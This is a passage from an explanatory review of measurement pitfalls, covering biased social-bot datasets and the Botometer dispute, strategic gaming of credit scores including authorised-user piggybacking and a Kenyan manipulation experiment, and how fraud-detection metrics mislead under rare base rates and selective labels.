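|---|---|---|---|---|
| cresci-2017 | 1 | 98% | 100% | 84% |
| TwiBot-20 | 1 | 82% | 87% | 55% |
| caverlee-2011 | 2 | 91% | 99% | 57% |
| gilani-2017 | 3 | 77% | 86% | 52% |
| rtbust-2019 | 4 | 71% | 93% | 53% |

(Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on bots and on humans, so guessing scores 50%.)

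The simple trees showed where the high scores came from. In cresci-2017, which contains the bots from the 2017 experiment, checking whether an account had ever tweeted the word "earthquake" was nearly enough to separate bots from humans. The human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters, in which an automated account replied to people who mentioned an earthquake and asked them for details. People who answered entered the dataset as verified humans. The word therefore reflects how the researchers found these people rather than whether an account is human.

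For TwiBot-20, the single question was whether Twitter had verified the account. The dataset's creators started from well-known verified users, worked outwards through their connections, and automatically labelled every verified account as human. In caverlee-2011, the account's creation date was an important clue. That dataset's creators spent about eight months from December 2009 collecting active spam accounts, few of which had been created long before the collection began.

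Such clues are of little use to a detector on other datasets, which fits the poor results in the last column. The result for cresci-2017 is probably better because some of its accounts also appear in other datasets and because the same research group used similar collection methods. The cross-dataset tests used only the few features shared by nearly all the datasets, such as the numbers of followers and tweets, so a detector that also used text and timing might work better across datasets. Hays and colleagues thought a more complex model was unlikely to help much. Adding more datasets of the same kind may not help either, because simple rules were also enough to identify which dataset a bot of a given type came from.

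In their 2023 reply, Cresci and colleagues object that comparing a rule fitted to one dataset with a general-purpose detector is unfair, and that verification should never have been a feature because the dataset's creators had used it to assign labels. Both points are right as advice for building detectors, but Hays and colleagues used their rules to show that the labels were predictable from the way people had collected the data, rather than to propose new detectors. Cresci and colleagues accept that the method can expose such biases. Hays and colleagues did not include TwiBot-22, the successor to TwiBot-20, in their analysis, so their work does not show whether the newer dataset has similar faults.

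### The dispute over Botometer

Social scientists used Botometer mainly to count the bots in a debate or among a politician's followers, usually by treating every account that scored above a chosen threshold as a bot. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested this practice on cases that should have been easy. For three months in 2019, they recorded the daily scores of 4,134 accounts, which included American and German politicians, openly automated bots, and users whom Botometer's developers had already labelled.

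They then reweighted the accounts so that 15% were bots, matching an earlier estimate for Twitter as a whole. With a threshold of 0.76, which one published study had used, Botometer's recall was 20% and its precision 59%. Out of 1,000 accounts, it would catch 30 of the 150 bots and wrongly flag about 21 of the 850 humans, a false positive rate of about 2.5%. If only 5% of the 1,000 accounts were bots, the same error rates would flag 10 bots and 23 humans. When the human accounts belonged to German politicians, precision was 24% even with 15% bots. Scores also varied over time, and 27% of the openly automated accounts were above the threshold on some days and below it on others.

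Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, checked accounts that Botometer had flagged in realistic settings. They repeated a study that had classified 9.9% of the followers of German political parties as bots in 2017. In 2019, with the same threshold, Botometer flagged 51.8%. They inspected 109 of the flagged accounts and judged that none was a bot. More than a fifth had posted only one tweet.

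Their second sample came from a shared list of supposed bots, compiled for a study of vaccine debates. Of the 121 accounts they could examine, 116 showed no sign of automation. Many belonged to doctors and researchers who used their real names. The other five were at least partly automated, but none spread criticism of vaccines.

Gallwitz and Kreil also argue that estimating the share of bots by counting accounts above a threshold is circular, because the best threshold depends on that share. Botometer offers a second score that assumes 15% of accounts are bots, but that estimate came from an earlier version of Botometer and was not checked manually. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser used the same estimate in their simulation, so the precision they report is uncertain too.

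Botometer's developers reject the broader conclusion. In *Botometer 101*, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the tool performs poorly on inactive accounts, languages other than English and new kinds of behaviour. But they accuse some critics of choosing small sets of accounts with many misclassifications to dismiss the whole field. In the 2023 reply, Yang and co-authors add that prominent people's accounts are a poor test because staff often manage them with special software. They also point out that Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the German study with a different Botometer model, which could explain the higher count.

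The first objection applies to the lists of politicians and Nobel laureates that Gallwitz and Kreil also tested, but not to their vaccine sample, which they took at regular intervals from a published study's full list of flagged accounts. Software management does not explain much either. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked 27 politicians with high scores and found only one whose account did anything like automation: it forwarded her Facebook posts. A change of model may well explain the jump from 9.9% to 51.8%, but if so, neither figure is a reliable count of bots.

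Gallwitz and Kreil go too far in the other direction when they say that the best guess for the number of social bots following the German parties is zero. They found none among 109 flagged accounts, but that is compatible with a bot rate of up to about 3%, or more than 7,000 of the 270,572 accounts that Botometer flagged. They also did not check the accounts that Botometer did not flag. They write that they have yet to see a credible example of a malicious social bot, which is hard to reconcile with the invented supporters in Rome.

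Version 4 of Botometer had an AUC of 0.99 in its developers' tests, meaning that a randomly chosen bot would score higher than a randomly chosen human 99% of the time. But those tests used accounts from the training datasets, and Hays and colleagues' results show that such a score may reveal little about other accounts. The developers and their critics both recommend checking a sample by hand in the setting under study. They disagree about whether researchers can compare whole distributions of scores instead of using thresholds. *Social Bots* (2023), a practical guide, recommends this, but Rauchfleisch and Kaiser advise against it because even groups made up entirely of humans had different distributions.

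### Accounts run by language models

A language model can write a fresh, fluent post each time, so repeated or clumsy wording is a weaker clue than it was. Detectors designed for accounts run by language models still score highly. *TRACE-Bot* (2026), which combines the content of posts with behavioural patterns, is about 98% accurate on each of two datasets of such accounts, Fox8-23 and BotSim-24. It was trained and tested on the same datasets, as the earlier near-perfect detectors were, so these figures don't show how well it would detect bots from another source.

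Network features are harder to fake than text because they depend partly on what other accounts do. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) tested whether these features still reveal bots when language-model accounts form a realistic network. Detectors that analyse connections had F1 scores of 60% to 70% on these accounts, compared with 85% to 95% on older datasets. In one test with a small language model, their accuracy was 61.9%, compared with 80.5% and 72.7% on two earlier simulations. Because the accounts were simulated, no platform could remove them and no real users could ignore them. The results are a reason for caution about relying on network structure, but they do not measure how many such accounts escape detection on a real site.

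Language models can be less accurate at detecting bots than a much simpler test. In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, La Gatta and colleagues (2026) gave language models examples of accounts and asked them to classify others. On TwiBot-20, the models were 67% accurate and missed 38% of the bots, while Hays and colleagues' single question about verification was 82% accurate on the same dataset. The language models were fairly small, openly available ones, so newer models may do better, but the verification question would be hard to beat on a dataset whose creators used verification to assign labels.

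La Gatta and colleagues trained their other detectors on TwiBot-20, cresci-2017 and caverlee-2011, then tested them against bots that adapt. This is more realistic than testing them on accounts held back from the same dataset. But one or two yes-or-no questions can still separate most of the bots from the humans in the training data.

### What outsiders can still measure

Twitter, now called X, ended free access to its data interface in 2023. Botometer had relied on that interface for an account's recent tweets and mentions, and researchers had needed it to check Botometer's results.

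Researchers can still study tweets collected earlier. BotometerLite, a simpler version of the tool, needs only the profile information stored with each tweet, so it can score accounts in an archive as they were at the time. Yang and colleagues caution that it may be less accurate for some kinds of bots. If an archive includes many accounts' posting times, researchers can also use it to check whether the accounts acted together, even if nobody can establish whether software or people ran them.

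Old accounts can be hard to check because some are no longer available. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) used Botometer to study 96,836 accounts that had endorsed cancer misinformation, but obtained scores for only 66.9% of them. Twitter had suspended 14.2% of the accounts, and most of the other unscored accounts had disappeared or become private. The researchers repeated their calculations with thresholds from 2.5 to 4 on the five-point scale, but changing the threshold can't classify accounts that have no score. If Twitter suspended bots more often than people, the remaining accounts would understate the share of bots.

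Researchers can get more reliable labels by buying fake accounts or creating their own, much as Venugopalan and colleagues bought bot traffic for their honey site. These labels can show whether a detector catches a known kind of bot, but not how common that kind is. To estimate the number of bots on a platform today, researchers would need a random sample of its active accounts and enough information to tell which are bots. The platforms have both, but Hays and colleagues note that platforms keep their detection methods secret and may have an incentive to misrepresent how many bots they have.

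## Does a better credit score mean a better borrower?

A lender eventually learns whether the people it approved repaid, which gives it an advantage over researchers who count social bots. But it can still be hard for the lender to tell whether a borrower who raised their score also became safer, which depends on how they raised it.

One way to raise a credit score in the United States is to pay to be added to a stranger's credit card account as an authorised user. An authorised user may use the account but is not liable for the charges, and the account's history, including years of on-time payments that someone else made, counts towards their own score. This is gaming, because apart from the fee, the buyer's income, debts and habits stay the same.

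Borrowers can also raise their scores by paying down a card balance, which lowers credit utilisation. This is improvement if the smaller monthly payments make them better able to get through a bad month.

Both changes can add the same number of points. A single feature can also move for either reason. For example, a borrower can lower their reported utilisation by shifting the balance to a lender that does not report to the credit bureau, and still owe the same amount.

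### Why past records cannot separate the two

John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt argued in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2020) that separating gaming from improvement requires knowledge of cause and effect. Suppose that 20% of borrowers with high utilisation default, compared with 5% of those with low utilisation. There are at least two possible explanations. Large card payments may push people into default, or an unstable income may lead people both to use up their credit limits and to default. In the second case, the card balance itself makes no difference.

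Suppose 1,000 borrowers with high utilisation pay down their cards because the lender rewards it. Under the first explanation, about 150 of them avoid a default. Under the second, none do, and the lender has approved 1,000 people who are as risky as before. The lender's old records could be identical in both cases, so collecting more records like them would not show the lender which explanation is right.

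Miller, Milli and Hardt prove more generally that designing a classifier that leads people to improve is at least as hard as a problem of causal inference. If a procedure could always design such a classifier, someone could apply it to two correlated variables, see which one the classifier rewards, and work out which causes the other. They prove a similar result for cost functions. A researcher who assumes that gaming takes a lot of effort and improvement takes little has already assumed the causal knowledge that the lender lacks.

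A lender can run an experiment to learn whether paying down card debt makes borrowers less likely to default. It could offer a randomly chosen group of borrowers a small reward for paying down their cards, then compare their default rate with everyone else's a year later. Comparing borrowers who paid down their cards on their own with those who didn't would be misleading, because the first group may have had more money to begin with.

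### Which rules can make useful effort worthwhile?

A lender that knows which changes are improvements still has to make them more attractive than gaming. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied when this is possible in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018). In their model, a person divides limited effort among several activities. Each activity raises one or more features, and the evaluator sees the features but not the activities.

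Suppose a borrower can spend money on three activities, with these invented effects:

| What the borrower does with $100 | Gain in the utilisation feature | Gain in the payment-record feature |
|---|---|---|
| Pays down debt | 4 | 3 |
| Moves a balance to a lender that does not report | 6 | 0 |
| Rents a place on an old account | 0 | 5 |

If the score counts only utilisation, moving the balance is the best use of the money. If it counts both features equally, paying down debt earns 7 points, compared with 6 and 5 for the two kinds of gaming. The second feature is worth including here even if it adds little predictive accuracy, because paying down debt improves both features and neither kind of gaming does.

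If gaming becomes cheap enough, no choice of weights will make borrowers repay debt instead. Suppose that $100 spent on moving balances raises the utilisation feature by 10, and $100 spent on renting raises the payment-record feature by 8. A borrower can then match the effect of $100 of debt repayment by spending $40 on the first trick and $37.50 on the second. Any score based on these features will be the same either way, and the borrower who games it has $22.50 left to raise it further.

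Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that an evaluator can induce an activity only if no other mix of activities produces equally good features for less effort. If that condition holds, a weighted sum of the features is enough to induce the activity. More complicated rules cannot induce anything else, as long as a better feature never lowers the score. The weights that induce the activity may differ from the ones that best predict repayment on past data.

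When people can really improve, classification can become easier. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025), by Idan Attias, Avrim Blum and colleagues, shows that a classifier can sometimes make no errors even when its developer knows the right threshold only approximately. Say a lender knows that the true cut-off for a good borrower lies somewhere between 600 and 620, and every applicant can truly improve by up to 20 points. The lender sets the threshold at 620. Applicants who start between 600 and 620 improve until they reach it, and are then good borrowers wherever the true cut-off lies. Applicants who start below 600 cannot reach it, and they weren't qualified. In the earlier 600-point example, where the added points were fake, a higher threshold only forced good applicants to fake points too. The result depends on every extra point being real, which lenders have trouble checking.

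### Renting a stranger's payment history

Authorised-user accounts show how hard it can be to remove a feature that people game. In *Credit Where None is Due?*, Federal Reserve economists Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010) used individual credit records to study these accounts and compare their importance across demographic groups.

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, requires lenders to consider accounts on which someone is an authorised user through their spouse. The rule makes sense because a spouse may help to manage an account that is legally in the other's name. But card issuers generally report all authorised users to the credit bureaus without indicating which are spouses, so a scoring model has to treat a wife of 20 years the same as a stranger who paid to be added last week. A trade called piggybacking, in which people pay to become authorised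 users on strangers' accounts, developed to exploit this.

Avery and colleagues concluded that piggybacking can raise scores materially, above all for people with few accounts or a short credit history. That is what one would expect, since a single old account changes the average of a short file much more than that of a long one. Their simulated score changes also varied with the score a person started from. These are selected values, presumably for the addition of a well-kept account, on a research scale from 0 to 100:

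| Original score | Simulated change |
|---|---|
| 0 | +7.0 |
| 6 | +10.2 |
| 24 | +4.5 |
| 43 | +12.7 |
| 61 | +10.5 |
| 80 | +4.6 |
| 94 | +0.1 |
| 100 | −1.5 |

In simulations by Avery and colleagues, scores rose most just below the middle of the scale, where a lender's cut-off may well fall. The very best scores fell slightly, perhaps because the added account was less impressive than the person's own. The simulations estimate how renting an account could change a score, but not how many people rented accounts or how many of those later defaulted.

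The obvious remedy is to ignore authorised-user accounts. Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, announced in 2007 that its next model, FICO 08, would do so. It reversed the decision in 2008 after consulting the Federal Reserve and the Federal Trade Commission. FICO 08 would still count the accounts but use a new, unpublished method to reduce the benefit of rented ones.

The Federal Reserve study partly supports the reversal. Avery and colleagues found that removing authorised-user accounts from scoring models had relatively little effect on people's scores but might make the models less predictive. So the feature carried some information about repayment despite the rental trade. An authorised user may share a household budget with the cardholder, which can help predict repayment even if being on the account doesn't make anyone repay. A model restricted to features that cause repayment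 would lose this information.

Borrowers also have reasons outside the scoring model to avoid piggybacking. The credit bureau Experian warns in *What Is Credit Card Piggybacking?* that although no law forbids paying for authorised-user status, a lender could consider it fraud to accept credit based on an inflated score. The score may also drop sharply once the rental ends, which borrowers who have paid down debt needn't worry about.

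### When lenders change who is behind the numbers

Mortgage brokers and loan officers also have a stake in the features, because they may earn money from each loan that goes through, whether or not the borrower repays. Uday Rajan, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig studied the effect of such incentives on US subprime mortgages in *The Failure of Models that Predict Failure* (2015).

Before the 2008 financial crisis, lenders increasingly securitised these mortgages, bundling them and selling investors the rights to the payments. Investors saw a limited set of features, such as the credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. A loan officer could know much more, for instance that an applicant's job was about to end. A lender has good reason to act on this knowledge if it keeps the loan, but gains little if it plans to sell, because the investor pays according to the reported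 features.

Rajan, Seru and Vig found that as securitisation increased, lenders came to set interest rates using only the reported features. Among borrowers with similar reported features, those who received loans became worse credit risks in ways that nobody reported. The interest rate also became a poorer predictor of default because it no longer reflected what else the lender knew.

Suppose that one in ten applicants with a credit score of 620 has a problem that a careful loan officer would notice. Half of these applicants would default, compared with 5% of the others. A lender that keeps its loans rejects the applicants with problems, so a model trained on its loans predicts a 5% default rate for a score of 620. If lenders then stop screening and approve everyone with that score, the default rate is 9.5%. The model underestimates the rate by almost half, even if every score is genuine.

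This matches the pattern that Rajan, Seru and Vig measured. A model for predicting defaults, estimated when securitisation was low, predicted too few defaults when securitisation was high. The errors were systematic and occurred among the borrowers for whom unreported information mattered most. The researchers warn that regulations relying on such models can fail in the same way.

In the strategic classification models described so far, a person changes their own features and the institution responds. Here each applicant's features could stay the same while the relation between features and default changed, because lenders changed which applicants they approved. A lender that watched only for suspicious changes in applicants' files would have missed this shift. Investors could have noticed it by comparing defaults among loans with equal scores from one year to the next, but only after the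 loans had started to fail.

### A field experiment in Kenya

Most evidence on strategic applicants in the theoretical literature comes from simulations. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, instead paid people in Kenya to change their behaviour and measured how well two kinds of scoring rule performed when they did. They modelled the experiment on digital credit, small loans that an app grants after analysing how the applicant uses their phone. An estimated 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding around the time of the experiment.

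Manipulation was already a problem for these lenders. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. This is one of the few publicly reported cases of a criminal working out what a particular model would accept.

The experiment had 1,557 participants, all adults who owned a smartphone and could travel to a research centre in Nairobi. They installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, including calls, texts, battery level and the apps they opened. Each week the app offered a challenge that could earn them a reward, usually up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings (about $10).

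**Measuring the cost of manipulation.** In the first 19 weeks, the researchers paid for single behaviours. They chose the behaviour and the rate at random, so in a given week one participant might earn 3 shillings for each evening text and another 10 shillings for each call received during working hours. Some rates were negative, so participants earned more by doing less. Each week, about a third of participants had no incentive to change anything, which showed how they normally used their phones.

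To turn the responses into costs, Björkegren and colleagues assumed that moving a behaviour *d* units away from its normal level costs a person ½*cd*². The first extra text is then almost free, and each further one costs more than the last. Someone who earns *b* for each unit does best to stop when the next unit costs as much as it earns, at *d* = *b*/*c*. Since the researchers chose *b* at random and could observe *d*, they could estimate *c*. The last column below shows what the estimates imply for a payment of one US cent, or roughly one shilling, per unit:

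| Behaviour | Estimated *c* | Implied extra units per week |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Calls with people outside the contact list | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Average length of a call, in seconds | 3.1 million | practically none |

Texts were cheap to send and easy to prompt, while calls cost more and needed someone to talk to. Participants could hardly shift averages. The estimates for individual behaviours are imprecise, but taken together, the responses to the rewards were far too large to be due to chance. The participant at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change behaviour as the one at the 10th, and self-reported skill with technology explained only a small part of this variation. According to Frankel and Kartik, this kind of variation makes scores less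 informative.

In the last phase, the app offered participants a reward if they looked like a certain type of person, for example "if the Sensing app guesses you are a high-income earner". Other challenges concerned intelligence, marital status, technical skill, and how sociable or active participants were on their phones. The app calculated the reward from at most three features, using one of two linear rules.

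The ordinary rule used LASSO, a standard method that picks a few predictive features and fits weights to them. It predicted best for people who behaved as usual. The robust rule used the weights that minimised prediction error after the expected manipulation, *b*/*c*, was added to each person's normal behaviour. Like Frankel and Kartik's flatter rule, it is by design somewhat less accurate on the existing data.

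For income, the two rules looked like this, in cents:

| | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | 301 | 305 |
| Each call made | +0.63 | +0.54 |
| Each text sent | −0.40 | −0.11 |
| Each text received | +0.07 | not used |
| Each text sent or received in the evening | not used | −0.12 |

The robust rule keeps most of the weight on calls, which are fairly hard to fake, and cuts the weight on outgoing texts by almost three-quarters.

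**Results with and without disclosure.** Some participants knew only which type of person the app was looking for. Others also saw the formula in plain language and had a calculator for trying out different amounts of each behaviour. The table gives the average results for all the challenges. The error is the typical gap, in dollars, between what the rule paid a person and what it should have paid given their true characteristics (the root mean squared error):

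| | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if nobody changes behaviour | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Expected by the researchers' model if they disclose the rule | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| Measured without disclosure | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Measured with disclosure | 4.64 | 4.13 |

With disclosure, the robust rule's error was 11% lower than the ordinary rule's, a difference that chance would rarely produce (*p* = 0.021). Without disclosure, the 2% difference could easily be noise. For the income challenge alone, the robust rule did 5% better with disclosure, but each rule had fewer than 100 weekly observations and the result is not statistically significant.

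Participants' behaviour fits these errors. When they did not know the formula, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction that the rule rewarded. Participants who wanted to look rich seem to have guessed wrong at least as often as right. When they could see the formula, 75.4% of the changes were in the rewarded direction, though few of these were individually significant.

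Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%, from $3.78 to $4.64. If the decision-maker switched to the robust rule when disclosing, the error would rise to only $4.13, which is 9.3% above that of the undisclosed ordinary rule. Björkegren and colleagues therefore estimate that robust rules remove 59% of the increase in error from disclosure. The standard errors are considerable, at 5.9 percentage points for the 23% increase, 4.2 for the 9.3% increase and 18.7 for the 59% reduction. Disclosing the robust rule raises its own error by about 11%, from $3.71 to $4.13.

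The cost model ranked rules better than it predicted the damage from manipulation. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed ordinary rule, far above the measured $4.64. In their 2026 appendix, the researchers suggest that the method works mainly by avoiding rules that are easy to manipulate, so precise cost estimates may not be essential. A lender could then start from rough estimates, which would make the method cheaper to use. When the researchers asked 171 people, including 13 experts, to guess how Kenyans would respond to payments, the costs implied by their answers correlated at 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, a rule based on these guesses beat the ordinary rule for income but not for intelligence.

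They also simulated the usual alternative, retraining the ordinary rule on the manipulated data. After about four rounds it was nearly as good as the robust rule, but then got worse. For intelligence, it eventually did worse than it would have without retraining.

Some features of the experiment probably favoured the robust rule. Björkegren and colleagues chose the challenges partly by whether the two rules differed enough, a criterion that was not in their original plan. They acknowledge that this tends to select targets that are sensitive to manipulation, so the average benefit may be smaller elsewhere. Many participants had also taken part in the cost measurements. But leaving out those who had practised any of the behaviours in a given rule hardly changed the result with disclosure (an error of $4.11 compared with $4.68).

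### Do paid phone tasks resemble borrowing?

Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so the experiment has no repayments or defaults. In other respects it resembles digital credit. Participants used their own phones in their daily lives, the app collected the kinds of data lenders collect, and the average weekly payment was similar in size to a typical digital loan, about $4.80.

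Borrowers face different incentives, though. They have to repay a loan with interest, while the participants could keep their rewards. Borrowers may also have months to work out what a lender looks for, and many can ask friends who were approved, whereas the participants faced a new challenge each week. A real lender usually approves or refuses at a threshold, which gives only applicants near the cut-off a reason to respond. Here each additional call paid a little more, so everyone had some reason to respond.

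The rules were also weak predictors. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income and in intelligence, partly because the participants were similar to one another and the researchers observed them for a short time. The experiment does not show how much accuracy a strong credit model with hundreds of features would lose.

The most important difference between the experiment and lending is that borrowers' responses can improve their ability to repay. Sending fewer texts for a week does not make anyone richer, so every response in the experiment was gaming. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) state that their model leaves out behaviours that affect the outcome, and that changes in such behaviours may be desirable. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania that they cite, qualifying for a larger loan was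 among the top five reasons people gave for saving money in a mobile account. Some of these people may have put money there only to look creditworthy, but others may have built up savings that would help them repay.

A robust rule that ignores this difference could do harm. It puts less weight on features that people can easily change, and credit utilisation is easier to change than the age of an account. If paying down debt prevents defaults, putting less weight on utilisation gives borrowers less reason to do it. A lender would need to estimate both how hard each feature is to manipulate and how changing it affects repayment, and the Kenyan method estimates only the first.

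### Applicants with a language model to help them

In Kenya, participants who did not know the formula often changed the wrong behaviour. A good adviser could correct such mistakes, and language models make advice and polished applications almost free. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's terms, language models can reduce the effort one activity takes without reducing the effort the others take.

A feature can become less informative when it gets much easier to produce. *Making Talk Cheap* (Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert, 2025) examines job applications on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short-term work. Before language models became widely available, employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who tailored their applications to the job, but afterwards they were not. Tailoring an application had taken effort, and employers could learn something about workers from their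 willingness to make that effort.

Galdin and Silbert then used a model fitted to the earlier data to simulate a market in which written applications carry no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The workers were freelancers, whose written pitches matter far more than a borrower's does.

A lender that gives weight to a written explanation of a missed payment, or to a small firm's business plan, could lose information in the same way. Features that record payments are less vulnerable to this. A borrower can learn from a language model to lower their utilisation before applying, but they still have to find the money or somewhere to hide the debt.

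## Why can a good test score mislead?

Banks and lenders normally test a classifier on past cases with known outcomes before they use it. The score can be badly wrong even if nobody games the classifier. The test may contain a far higher share of fraud than real payments do, leave out everyone the old system refused, or give the model information it would not have had at the time.

### When fraud is rare

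Suppose 0.1% of a bank's 1,000,000 payments are fraudulent, and its detector has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The detector flags 900 of the 1,000 frauds and 9,990 of the 999,000 legitimate payments. Precision is therefore 900 ÷ 10,890, or 8.3%, which means about eleven out of twelve alerts are false.

Now suppose researchers test the same detector on 1,000,000 payments, half of them fraudulent. It catches 450,000 frauds and flags 5,000 legitimate payments, so its precision is 98.9%. Recall and the false positive rate are the same as before, and only the mix of cases has changed. The general formula is:

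precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

For this detector, it gives:

| Base rate of fraud | Precision | False alarms per fraud caught |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 0.01 |
| 1% | 47.6% | 1.1 |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 11 |
| 0.015% | 1.3% | 74 |

The last row uses the share that the EBA and ECB reported for all payments in 2024.

Readers can use the formula to check published results. *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance* (Hayat and Magnier, 2025) lists a card fraud study that reported 99.6% recall and a 0.2% false positive rate. In the card data the paper examines, 0.17% of payments are fraudulent. At that base rate, a detector with those rates would have a precision of about 46%, so more than half of its alerts would be false.

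Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, does not reveal the problem. The detector in the first example makes 10,090 mistakes in a million decisions, so it is 99.0% accurate. A program that approves every payment makes only 1,000 mistakes and is 99.9% accurate. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) uses a real bank's records of online applications to open an account. About 1% of the applications were fraudulent, so calling all of them legitimate would have been almost 99% accurate.

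Researchers often report the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, instead. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. Neither quantity depends on the base rate, so the AUC is the same in every row of the table while precision falls from 98.9% to 1.3%. Half of the curve's width also covers false positive rates above 50%, which no bank would tolerate. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) shows a curve that looks excellent, with 99% of attacks caught at a false positive rate of 1%. If there are 100 legitimate cases for every attack, that detector raises 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches.

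### Measures that fit the job

One alternative is to compare recall at a fixed false positive rate that the business can accept. According to *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, banks usually cap the rate at 5% when they screen applications for new accounts, because customers may leave if the bank wrongly suspects them of fraud. The cap has to suit the volume of cases, since a 5% rate would produce about 50,000 false alarms among a million payments. Arp and colleagues suggest that researchers who want to compare whole curves calculate the AUC only up to a false positive rate that staff could handle.

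If investigators review the alerts, precision among the alerts they can check in a day is more informative. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues recommend counting cards instead of payments, because an investigator who calls a cardholder checks all the recent payments on the card. In their example, investigators check 100 cards and find fraud on 40, on a day when only 50 cards had any. The precision is 40%, but even a perfect detector would have reached only 50%, so this one achieved 80% of the maximum. The bank can calculate the 80% only later, when it knows how many cards had fraud that day.

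Neither measure depends on the amounts. Suppose thieves make 90 fraudulent payments of €20 and ten of €2,000. A detector that catches only the small ones has a recall of 90% and saves €1,800, while one that catches only the large ones has a recall of 10% and saves €20,000. The most direct measure for a bank is therefore the money it loses, including the cost of reviews and lost customers. But Dal Pozzolo and colleagues warn that models trained to avoid expensive misses may produce more false alarms than investigators can check. The maximum possible loss also changes from month to month, so a bank should compare savings as a share of that maximum.

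Which model ranks best can depend on the measure used. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, ran controlled tests on 2,047 public datasets, most of them unrelated to fraud. Switching measures changed the ranking of the models on 31% of the datasets.

### Applicants who never got a loan

All these measures require the true outcome of each case, but a lender knows the outcomes only of the loans it made. When earlier decisions determine which outcomes are known, those outcomes are called selective labels.

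Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan. The lender approves everyone with a high credit score. Its loan officers also approve 40 people with low scores because they know something reassuring that is not in the records, such as a signed contract for a new job.

| | Applicants | Would default if approved | Approved | Defaults on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 600 | 30 (5%) | 600 | 30 (5%) |
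| Low score | 400 | 100 (25%) | 40 | 2 (5%) |

In the lender's records, people with low scores default exactly as often as people with high scores. A model trained on these 640 loans would give the score no weight, and a test on loans held back from the same records would show that ignoring the score doesn't reduce accuracy. If the lender then approved everyone, 130 of the 1,000 borrowers would default, or 13%, compared with 5% in its records.

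Lenders use reject inference to try to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid. A lender can train a model on its approved loans and use the predictions to fill in the missing outcomes. In the example, the model would predict a 5% default rate for the 360 refused applicants, or 18 defaults, when the true number is 98. The lender could instead count each approved applicant with a low score ten times, so that the 40 stand for all 400. That gives an estimate of 20 defaults, when the true number is 100. Both methods assume that refused applicants repay as often as approved applicants with the same recorded features. The lender can't test this assumption with its own records, because they don't show how refused applicants would have repaid.

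A credit bureau may know whether some of the refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders. These are real outcomes, but they cover only people whom another lender approved, perhaps for a smaller loan or at a higher rate.

The most reliable method is to approve a random sample of the people the lender would normally refuse. If the lender approved 36 of the 360, about ten would default. With so few loans, the estimated default rate could easily fall between 13% and 42%, but even 13% would show that the records were misleading. The lender loses money on the extra defaults, and a more precise estimate requires more of these loans, which would lead to more defaults.

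### Fraud that nobody has reported yet

A bank eventually gets a label for nearly every card payment it approves, but the label may be late or wrong. Suppose thieves make 1,000 fraudulent payments in a week. The detector flags 600, and investigators confirm them at once. Of the 400 it misses, cardholders report 100 within a week and another 200 over the next two months. Nobody notices the last 100, so the bank records them as genuine.

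After one week, the detector appears to have caught 600 of 700 frauds, a recall of 86%. After two months, it appears to have caught 600 of 900, or 67%. The true recall is 60%. A bank that compared last week's recall with one from the spring would think its detector had improved, when the only difference was that cardholders had had less time to report last week's frauds.

Unreported fraud also puts a new model at a disadvantage. If the new model flags 100 fraudulent payments that nobody noticed, a test on the bank's records counts them as false alarms. The bank could call the cardholders to check, but after several months they may not remember a small purchase.

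Loan outcomes take even longer to appear. Default usually means being at least 90 days late, so if the first payment is due after a month, a borrower who never pays does not count as a default until the fourth month. A set of three-month-old loans therefore has no defaults under this definition, however bad the borrowers are. A lender that waits two years has nearly complete outcomes, but only for people who applied two years ago. Their circumstances may have been different from those of current applicants, and they had less time to learn what the lender rewards.

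### Learning only from the alerts

Most of the labels that a bank gets quickly come from investigators who check the cards its detector flags, so the detector determines many of the cases on which the bank will train the next one. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues measured the effects of this loop and of late labels using two sets of online card payments, 21.8 million from 2013–14 and 54.8 million from 2014–15. The data are more than a decade old, so the results are better evidence of how the loop works than of how well today's detectors perform.

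In their simulation, investigators checked 100 cards a day, and all other labels arrived a week later. The researchers trained one random forest only on the investigators' cases and another only on the delayed labels, then averaged the two scores. They compared this combination with each model alone, with a single model trained on all the available labels, and with an ideal model that learned the true class of every payment straight away. These are the results for 2014–15:

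| Labels used for training | Frauds among the top-ranked payments | Fraudulent cards among the 100 checked | AUC |
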